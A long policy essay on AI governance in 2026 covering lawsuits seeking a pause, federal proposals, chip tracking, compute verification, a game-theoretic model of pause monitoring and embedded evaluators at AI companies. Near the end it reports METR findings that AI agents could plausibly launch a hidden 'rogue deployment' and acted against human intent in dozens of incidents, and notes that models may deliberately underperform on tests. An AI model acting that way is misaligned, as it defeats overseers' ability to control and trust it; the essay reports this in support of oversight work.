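Four days before California sued, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in the same San Francisco court. They asked for something close to a pause, an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

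Much of their evidence is the companies' own warnings. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Amodei's 2025 estimate of a 25% chance of a disastrous outcome. The complaint also cites Anthropic's stock market filing of 10 November, in which the company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. That possible shortfall supports the case for preventing such a disaster instead of compensating people afterwards.

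The injunction would be an unusually strong commitment device. It would bind five leading developers at once, a judge could punish disobedience as contempt of court, and the companies would not need an agreement that could break antitrust law. They would also stop where they are, so the leader would keep its lead. But developers outside the case would remain free to overtake all five.

The plaintiffs face serious legal obstacles. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private party must have lost money or property because of the conduct, but the attorney general need not have. A judge would have to accept that developing a new model is a public nuisance before it has harmed anybody. The court would also need a way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another, and the industry has not agreed on one. A judge may well prefer to leave such a large decision to elected lawmakers.

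Narrower requests may do better. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Either order would bind only OpenAI.

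### From blocking releases to blocking training

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the federal government be able to "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on worldwide annual revenue and rise with repeated violations. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

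These companies would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The government would review the thresholds every year and eventually replace the count of operations with capability tests, because developers will need less and less computing power to build a dangerous model.

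In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. A government agency could test the models or license private organisations to do so. The power to block a release would cover only four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The essay leaves unclear who would bear the burden of proof. An aircraft maker has to show that a design is safe before selling it. One passage likewise calls for stopping models that fail to meet high safety standards, but another calls for the government to act when it finds that a model presents unacceptable risks. If tests are inconclusive, as they were with Astra, the first wording keeps the model off the market, while the second may allow its release.

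The June proposal concentrated on release, which left a gap for a race in which companies use unreleased models to build better ones. Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further, with five principles for legislation:

- Developers must assess risks when they start training a frontier model and when they start using it in-house, as well as before release, and must disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit models, and regulators can block releases, training or internal use.
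- Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers must observe the 60-to-90-day wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and a qualified agency can extend it.
- Regulators can stop training or deployment above set capability levels if safety and security have not kept up.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that the authorities would have to follow clearly defined procedures to block a model. Diario TI compares the embedded evaluators to bank supervision. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory because a single company that ignores voluntary standards could endanger the public, a problem that voluntary measures such as Anthropic's own delay cannot solve.

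Under the waiting period, no American developer would lose ground to another, but all could lose ground to Chinese developers. If every American developer produced two new generations a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each, it would lose at most four to six months a year. By simple arithmetic, a lead of six to 12 months would then last between one and three years if Chinese developers kept their pace. The real loss would be smaller because other research continues during the wait. Amodei would also tighten controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, so that foreign rivals could not continue at full speed.

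He wants any federal law to set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas. Companies would also remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and thinks liability is vital but not enough on its own.

### A new Congress and an unwilling President

The midterm elections of November 2026 made such a law more likely, though it is still unlikely to pass soon. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need four Republican votes to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that lets 41 senators stop most bills. Overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, so if every member voted and every Democrat voted in favour,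 they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Trump objects to measures that could slow the industry and favours "self-policing" through arrangements such as the White House Accord. The legislative framework his administration sent Congress in March covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Supporters of a limit on frontier development would have to add it to an agenda with very different priorities.

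The proposals in Congress vary widely in strength. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Other Democrats would give AI companies federal charters, as banks have. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers liable when their AI does something that would be unlawful for a person. Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* rates bipartisan bills as more likely to pass, and lists the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act among those suited to the Senate's 60-vote threshold. But it says many proposals may fail to become law before the 2028 elections.

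Public opinion favours action. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That figure includes voters angry about local electricity bills and construction as well as those who fear AI, so it is a poor guide to support for a limit on training.

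Congress can also act without passing a new regulatory law. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points to subpoenas, hearings and control over agency budgets. House Democrats have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. If the companies complied and the committees published the reports, rivals would learn of some problems much sooner than under SB 53.

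For now, the states set the binding rules, and the federal government is trying to limit them. In December 2025 Trump ordered several agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and told them to consider withholding some federal grants (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. Congress could override state law, but the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight*). The new majorities make another attempt less likely to succeed.

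### Whether the largest companies would write the rules

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, calls Amodei's November plan the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that rules for companies with many lawyers let incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is also hostile to the plan, reports his criticism.

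The history of SB 53 only partly supports the first charge. Anthropic backed the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless it was amended, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill. The industry would probably have welcomed the law if it had expected to profit from it as a barrier to entry. The revenue threshold also spares start-ups. But a duty to publish a safety framework is easiest to meet for a company that already has one, as Anthropic did.

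Exempting small companies creates a different gap in the rules. Under Anthropic's June thresholds, a developer that earned $400 million from AI and spent $900 million on research would be exempt even if its model were as dangerous as the leaders' models. Lowering the thresholds would close this gap but put more of the burden on challengers.

Le Pogam's worry about officials is harder to answer. An agency that can stop a training run can use that power to favour one company, punish a critic of the government or demand political concessions. Anthropic's proposal restricts the grounds for blocking a release and calls for protection against favouritism. It would also help if the agency had to publish its reasons and developers could appeal quickly to a court. But a thorough court review of every decision could delay a stop order until the run had finished, so the order would have to apply during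 the appeal.

### Whether companies would leave

A developer might move to escape a strict law, and California has a lot to lose. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. An enforcer whose government depends on two companies has a reason to treat them leniently, even if neither threatens to leave. Bonta's suit suggests that this has not stopped California from enforcing its laws so far.

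Developers' threats to leave are weak under current American laws, because no company would move to avoid a penalty worth 11 minutes of revenue. The threats become stronger as the rules start to constrain what developers do, since a developer facing a long ban on training would have a real reason to train elsewhere.

A developer can't escape a rule on sales by moving unless it also gives up the customers the rule covers. The EU AI Act works this way, so it applies to companies based in San Francisco that sell in the EU. A limit on training is easier to escape, although a company can't quickly move its data centres, electricity supply and staff. A federal law would prevent companies from avoiding the limit by moving to another state. To prevent them from avoiding it by moving abroad, the government would need to control chip exports or reach agreements with the host countries.

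### Whether the law can keep up

The existing laws are discouragingly slow. An Illinois law passed in 2026 doesn't require audits until 2028. Amodei writes that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "the full country of geniuses", his phrase for a data centre full of systems as capable as the best human experts. He also defends the caution about regulation in 2023 and 2024, arguing that nobody knew then exactly which dangers would appear or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks.

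Irreplaceable, the campaign linked to one of the nonprofits in the San Francisco suit, proposes pausing frontier development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress enough time to write good legislation. But Congress would first have to pass a law imposing the pause, and that bill would face the same filibuster and veto.

A more practical answer is to put the duty to stop in the statute and let an agency set the thresholds. Anthropic's annual review of the thresholds and the extendable waiting period both work this way. The agency could respond to a new danger in weeks, without another vote in Congress. It could also relax a threshold just as quickly, so rivals relying on the law would need to know how easily a new administration could get it to do so.

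## Monitoring chips and training runs

A legal limit on training deters a developer only if somebody would notice a forbidden run. The equipment is hard to copy or hide, unlike the code and data behind a model. A frontier training run takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling. The 220,000 chips in the Colossus 1 data centre would draw about 220 megawatts, assuming about a kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

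That is why most proposals for checking on AI development start with compute, the processing power these chips provide. Compute is also countable, so an inspector who knows how many chips a country has and how long they have been running can work out the largest training run it could have completed.

The supply chain is also narrow, with fewer than 20 factories making the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They ask how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement, assuming that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars and would have physical possession of its chips. They want monitoring to make a forbidden training run by such a government take, for example, more than 100 times as long. Weaker checks could still help, especially in combination,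 and a check that worked against a state would be more than enough for a company.

Monitoring involves three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that a reported model evaluation is genuine.

### Finding the chips

The low-tech way to monitor AI chips is to count them. Each government declares which of its data centres contain AI chips and keeps a register of the chips' serial numbers. Inspectors visit and compare a random sample of chips with the register. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits show whether anyone has removed a chip. Nuclear arms treaties have used this kind of monitoring, and Scher and Thiergart think governments could start at once if they were willing to let inspectors in.

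Inspectors can check a register of chips by sampling a small number at random. If 5% of the registered chips are missing, an inspector who checks 60 has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, whether the site holds 10,000 chips or 100,000. But this method covers only registered chips. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. New chips are easier to track because inspectors can start at the factory.

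The high-tech method gets the chip to report its own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow the area. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

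The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so the method works only if nobody can extract the key. Each side must also trust that the other has not built a secret weakness into the design. Nvidia's H100 chip has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand a determined government and thought that well-protected chips were at least two years away. Those chips would then take over a year to replace most of the world's stock. It may be quicker to seal existing chips in a box with a small secure processor, designed so that the chip destroys itself if anyone tampers with the box. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to make and fit the boxes, but someone would first have to find the chips.

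### Location checks in the United States

A simpler version of chip tracking is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software collects operating data on each server and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Nvidia's two newest chip families it also uses cryptography to confirm that the hardware is authentic. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that it estimates location partly from how long signals take to arrive.

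Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, less than half the number in Colossus 1 alone. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It has not given a start date. The number of chips covered shows how widely customers have installed the software but, as TecnoAndroid points out, does not measure how well the software catches diverted chips.

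Congress is close to making some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. The Act had not become law by 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

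The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but Nvidia's November announcement makes his account more believable.

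The Act may be weaker than its supporters suggest. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version did not require location-tracking technology or a remote off switch, and it let the Commerce Department waive some requirements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" site audits would satisfy the Act and that the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection to periodic audits is sound, because a company that knows when auditors are coming can prepare for them. Visits need to be random or at very short notice.

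A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this by requiring licences for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The operator of such a data centre may also need a licence before it starts supplying those companies from chips it already has, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

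All these American measures enforce export controls. They could slow a Chinese breakout, in which China breaks an agreement and races for a decisive lead. But they give China no information about chips inside the United States, so they cannot reassure it that American developers have stopped. A shared pause would require each country to inspect the other.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once the inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what those chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart use the example of a ban on training runs above an agreed size. They would first set aside equipment that cannot contribute much to such a run, such as ordinary office computers. For the rest, they describe compute accounting, in which a data centre shows that it has too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run.

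A data centre that runs 10,000 chips continuously for 90 days uses 21.6 million chip-hours. If a forbidden run needs 5 million, the operator must account for more than 16.6 million, or about 77% of the total, to rule out such a run at that site alone. Inspectors must also add up the unexplained hours across sites, because several data centres can share a run.

The table lists four ways to account for the hours, with Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of how long each would take to develop.

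| Method | What it measures | Who checks | What both sides must trust | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Whether a piece of declared work gives the declared result | Inspectors in a shared data centre | The shared data centre leaks nothing | 1–5 years |
| Limits on connections | How much data can pass between groups of chips | Inspectors with cameras | Nobody changes the network unseen | Under 1 year |
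| Power and network readings | Whether activity matches an approved pattern | Inspectors with brief access to the code | The code on display is the code that runs | Under 2 years |
| Secure processors | A chip's operations, memory or connections | The processor, under rules set by an international body | The processor has no hidden weakness | 2–5 years |

Re-running parts of the training gives the most information. As a model trains, the operator saves copies of it and keeps the data and settings needed to repeat each stage. An inspector picks a stage at random, starts from the saved copy and checks whether the computation gives the result the operator reported. If 5% of the declared stages are false, re-running 60 stages chosen at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, as with the missing chips. This takes far less computing power than the original run, but the inspectors need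 the code and the model itself, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. The two governments would also have to agree on a data centre where neither feared being spied on.

Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, so the chips can do 50% more work than was declared without any cheating. An accounting scheme must allow for that difference without leaving room for a hidden run.

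Limits on the connections between chips reveal much less. When thousands of chips train one model together, they constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it. Chips that answer users' questions mostly send and receive text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers, but they couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the best options if governments need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and doesn't require access to code.

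The limits would hinder work with images and video, which need faster connections than text. They also work better for enforcing rules on pretraining than on reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, much as it does in ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover training after pretraining and everyday use too.

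Measuring electricity use from outside is the least intrusive check and, by itself, one of the weakest. Training and ordinary use tend to draw power differently, but a government could probably disguise the difference with an overhead of about 20%. Scher and Thiergart propose strengthening this check by letting an inspector read the code of approved programs once, while instruments record the programs' power use and network traffic. The inspector could then leave, watch only the instruments, and return if the readings changed. They report that earlier attempts to identify programs from such measurements have worked well, though it isn't clear how stable the patterns are over time.

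Secure processors inside the data centre would check compliance. They could record what a chip had in its memory, restrict which other chips it communicated with, or stop it when its licence expired. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* later set out these chip-based commitments in more detail. If they worked, an international body could change the rules remotely, and inspectors might not need to know where the chips were.

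The development times in the table hold only if somebody works on the technology. Until it is mature, governments would have to compensate by giving inspectors more access. In an emergency, they could agree to switch chips off, which is easy to verify but would shut down any useful service that depends on them.

### Confirming that an evaluation is genuine

If an agreement is based on what models can do, the parties need to know that a reported test result is real and belongs to the right model. Otherwise, a developer could test a weak model and use a stronger one.

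Scher and Thiergart's main solution is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that runs only code that both the tester and the developer have approved. It hides the tester's questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester. The processor also calculates a short fingerprint of the model and its code, and signs it with the chip's secret key. An inspector later compares this fingerprint with one taken from the system in everyday use. If even one number in the model has changed, the fingerprints differ.

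Developers often adjust a model between testing and release, so requiring an exact match may be impractical. They could instead use a secure log of every change to show that the released version differs only slightly from the tested one. The hardware was not ready in 2024 either. Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and Nvidia had not designed it to resist advanced physical attacks. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a dependable way to match fingerprints would take one to four years.

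Governments have simpler options in the meantime. Inspectors can watch in person as the developer's staff run the tests. If the model is already on sale, an outside evaluator can repeat the tests through the public service and check whether the model performs about as well as the developer reported. Intelligence agencies can look for signs that a country is using a much stronger model than the one it submitted, although secret use in AI research or hacking would be hard to spot.

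None of this improves the test, and a model may deliberately underperform on it. A perfect fingerprint would have proved that GPT-6 Astra was the model tested, but the testers still could not have said whether it was safe.

### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Monitoring that detects breaches quickly enough at the start of a pause may be too slow later. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, firms can keep to a slow pace only if they discover breaches quickly, and the longest tolerable delay stays the same over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that this limit would shrink during a real pause.

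Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first the follower owes 81% of its progress to ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up.

Suppose both countries pause training of stronger models but keep installing chips. The visible gap between their models stays the same, but a secret programme that begins later in the pause has more chips and moves faster. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. On that assumption, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years.

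The response window is the catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breach, the leader would still be ahead if the breach had begun on the first day of the pause, but the follower would have overtaken it if the breach had begun a year in.

Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while its rival pauses gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs rank in the same order as those in the two-developer table.

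The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and control of the future at 4, and that they share control equally unless one breaks away. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Pausing reduces a country's payoff by 0.2, and advancing reduces it by 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that breaks away.

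Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a breach that was under way. If the response window is w months, the chance that they discover it in time is:

1 − e^(−mw)

If the cheating is discovered in time, the rival resumes and the cheating country's payoff falls by 2.2, from 3.2 to 1.0. Successful cheating gains only 0.7 over complying, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. That requires mw to be at least 0.383. If the window halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

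Inspections at intensity m reduce each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, so neither will accept an intensity above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, deterrence needs a window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the proposed 36-month pause, so that is the last review date at which both countries would agree to continue.

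At the month 18 review, for instance, the window is 7.10 months and the required intensity is 0.0539. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 1.46, to 1.04, barely more than the 1.0 it would get by racing. By month 24 only 0.70 is left, so both would rather race.

The last review date depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Last supportable review date |
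|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower also matches the leader's safety research, with verification | Month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never supportable |

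The dates deserve little weight. Gan says the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. When he replaces the chosen risks with those produced by his own simulation, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader's threat to restart after a breach is not credible, because racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the simulation the leader still reaches the final milestone first.

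Deterrence is also a lower standard than safety. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that rate to 10% from the first day, the countries would need an intensity of about 0.19, more than three times what either will accept in the example.

Gan also assumes that every finding is true. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres every month and 1% of the checks gave a false alarm, there would be about 120 false alarms a year. A government that resumed training after each one would soon destroy the agreement, but if it waited for confirmation, it would have less time to respond.

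The general argument is more persuasive than the numbers. Chips accumulate during a pause unless the agreement limits them too, so an inspection schedule that works in the first year may be too slow in the third. Gan suggests tightening the detection standard over time or ending the pause earlier.

Better algorithms would further shorten the time a forbidden training run takes. In Gan's model, research into more capable AI stops during the pause, but people might keep finding ways to train the same system with less compute. Suppose a hidden cluster of chips would need 12 months for a forbidden run. If the compute required halves in a year, a run that starts a year later takes six months. If the cluster has also quadrupled in size by then, the run takes six weeks. Inspectors who came every three months would have about four chances to catch the 12-month run but might miss the six-week one.

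### What monitoring can miss

Undeclared chips are the most basic problem, and a register has to be almost complete to rule them out. If the world has 5 million AI chips and the register misses 1% of them, those 50,000 could be enough for a large training run. Chip smuggling is already a big business. In March American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

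Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centres. They think such searches might find sites with more than 50,000 chips but not small ones. Factories would document every transfer, and inspectors would monitor the factories. Informants could also help. A bill passed by the US Senate would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Those rewards cover breaches of American export law, so a shared pause would need a similar scheme.

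Smaller and scattered training runs are harder to monitor. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Inspectors could monitor much smaller data centres, perhaps down to a few hundred chips, but that would require many more inspections. Governments could reduce the burden by moving AI chips into fewer buildings, and companies could still own the chips and use them remotely. Chip designers could also make processors that run finished models well but train new ones very badly. Some existing chips specialise in running models, but owners could probably adapt several of them for training.

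Some research gains need little compute, so limits on large training runs would miss them. Besides lowering the compute threshold and testing finished models, a regulator can monitor the researchers themselves. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI or the chips behind it, few enough for inspectors to interview and for governments to notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But an interview may not reveal an idea that a researcher wants to hide, and AI systems are taking over some of the work these experts do. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that their methods for checking training runs would work if a superintelligent system were helping to defeat them.

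Inspections can expose secrets. A visitor who reads the code may learn how to build a rival model, and one who counts chips may see something of military value. The proposed technical solution is to give inspectors only the conclusion, such as "this run was below the limit". Secure processors, shared data centres and perhaps an AI reviewer that both sides trust could report in this way, but none was ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote. Governments can also keep AI data centres away from military bases, so that inspectors can enter the data centres without gaining access to the bases.

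Gan's monitoring cost includes only the resources that inspections use, not this exposure. If a government considered the loss of secrecy as bad as spending those resources, its monitoring cost would double, and in his example the two countries would never begin the pause.

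## Evaluators, auditors and whistleblowers inside companies

An inspector who counts chips can work out how much computing a developer has done, but not what it was for. A developer could keep to a limit on large training runs while using its best unreleased model to find better ways to train the next one. Someone would need access to the company's staff, code and records to detect this. With that access, an evaluator can also test unreleased models, read research plans and try to defeat safeguards the company says are working.

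Albert Ziegler's team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models from developers including OpenAI and Anthropic. He says outside tests can show whether a model can do a dangerous task. To judge whether the whole system is dangerous, evaluators may also need its instructions, tools, permissions, security controls and logs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story.

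Rivals also want to know how far a company has automated its own research. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. The report made people in the field worry that the leading companies were close to AI that builds its successors without human help.

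### From reading documents to having a desk

Outside reviewers used to work mostly from what a company chose to send them. For a review in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, for a later review, METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. A reviewer who relies on access granted by the company can check its reasoning but may not know what the company left out.

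On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to a developer, with offices, badges and company laptops, the Associated Press reported. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

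Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material. A Reuters story published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

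Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. Only METR is in the top tier, and the others have less freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

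OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which employees the team talks to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
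| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

This access is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

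In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and credits OpenAI for starting voluntarily. He also points out that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That job matters most for a shared pause. An evaluator that studies only whether models deceive people could do excellent work without learning that the company had broken an agreement. Transluce's publishing restriction creates a similar problem, because a company that was cheating would probably keep the forbidden model internal. Transluce can give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but rivals will not see them.

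### One evaluator inside four companies

METR had already shown that competing developers will let the same evaluator assess them. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, could read the models' written reasoning, and received non-public information about how the companies used the models.

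The pilot examined whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR looked at what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of agents acting against human intent.

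The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published, but METR says they had no editorial control. It also says that, except where the report notes otherwise, it left out nothing important to its conclusions. The assessment did not cover indirect ways AI could undermine human control. The companies had made no promises to one another, so METR had none to check. Participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline the next assessment.

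### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders a closer look at one failure. In July OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what happened next.

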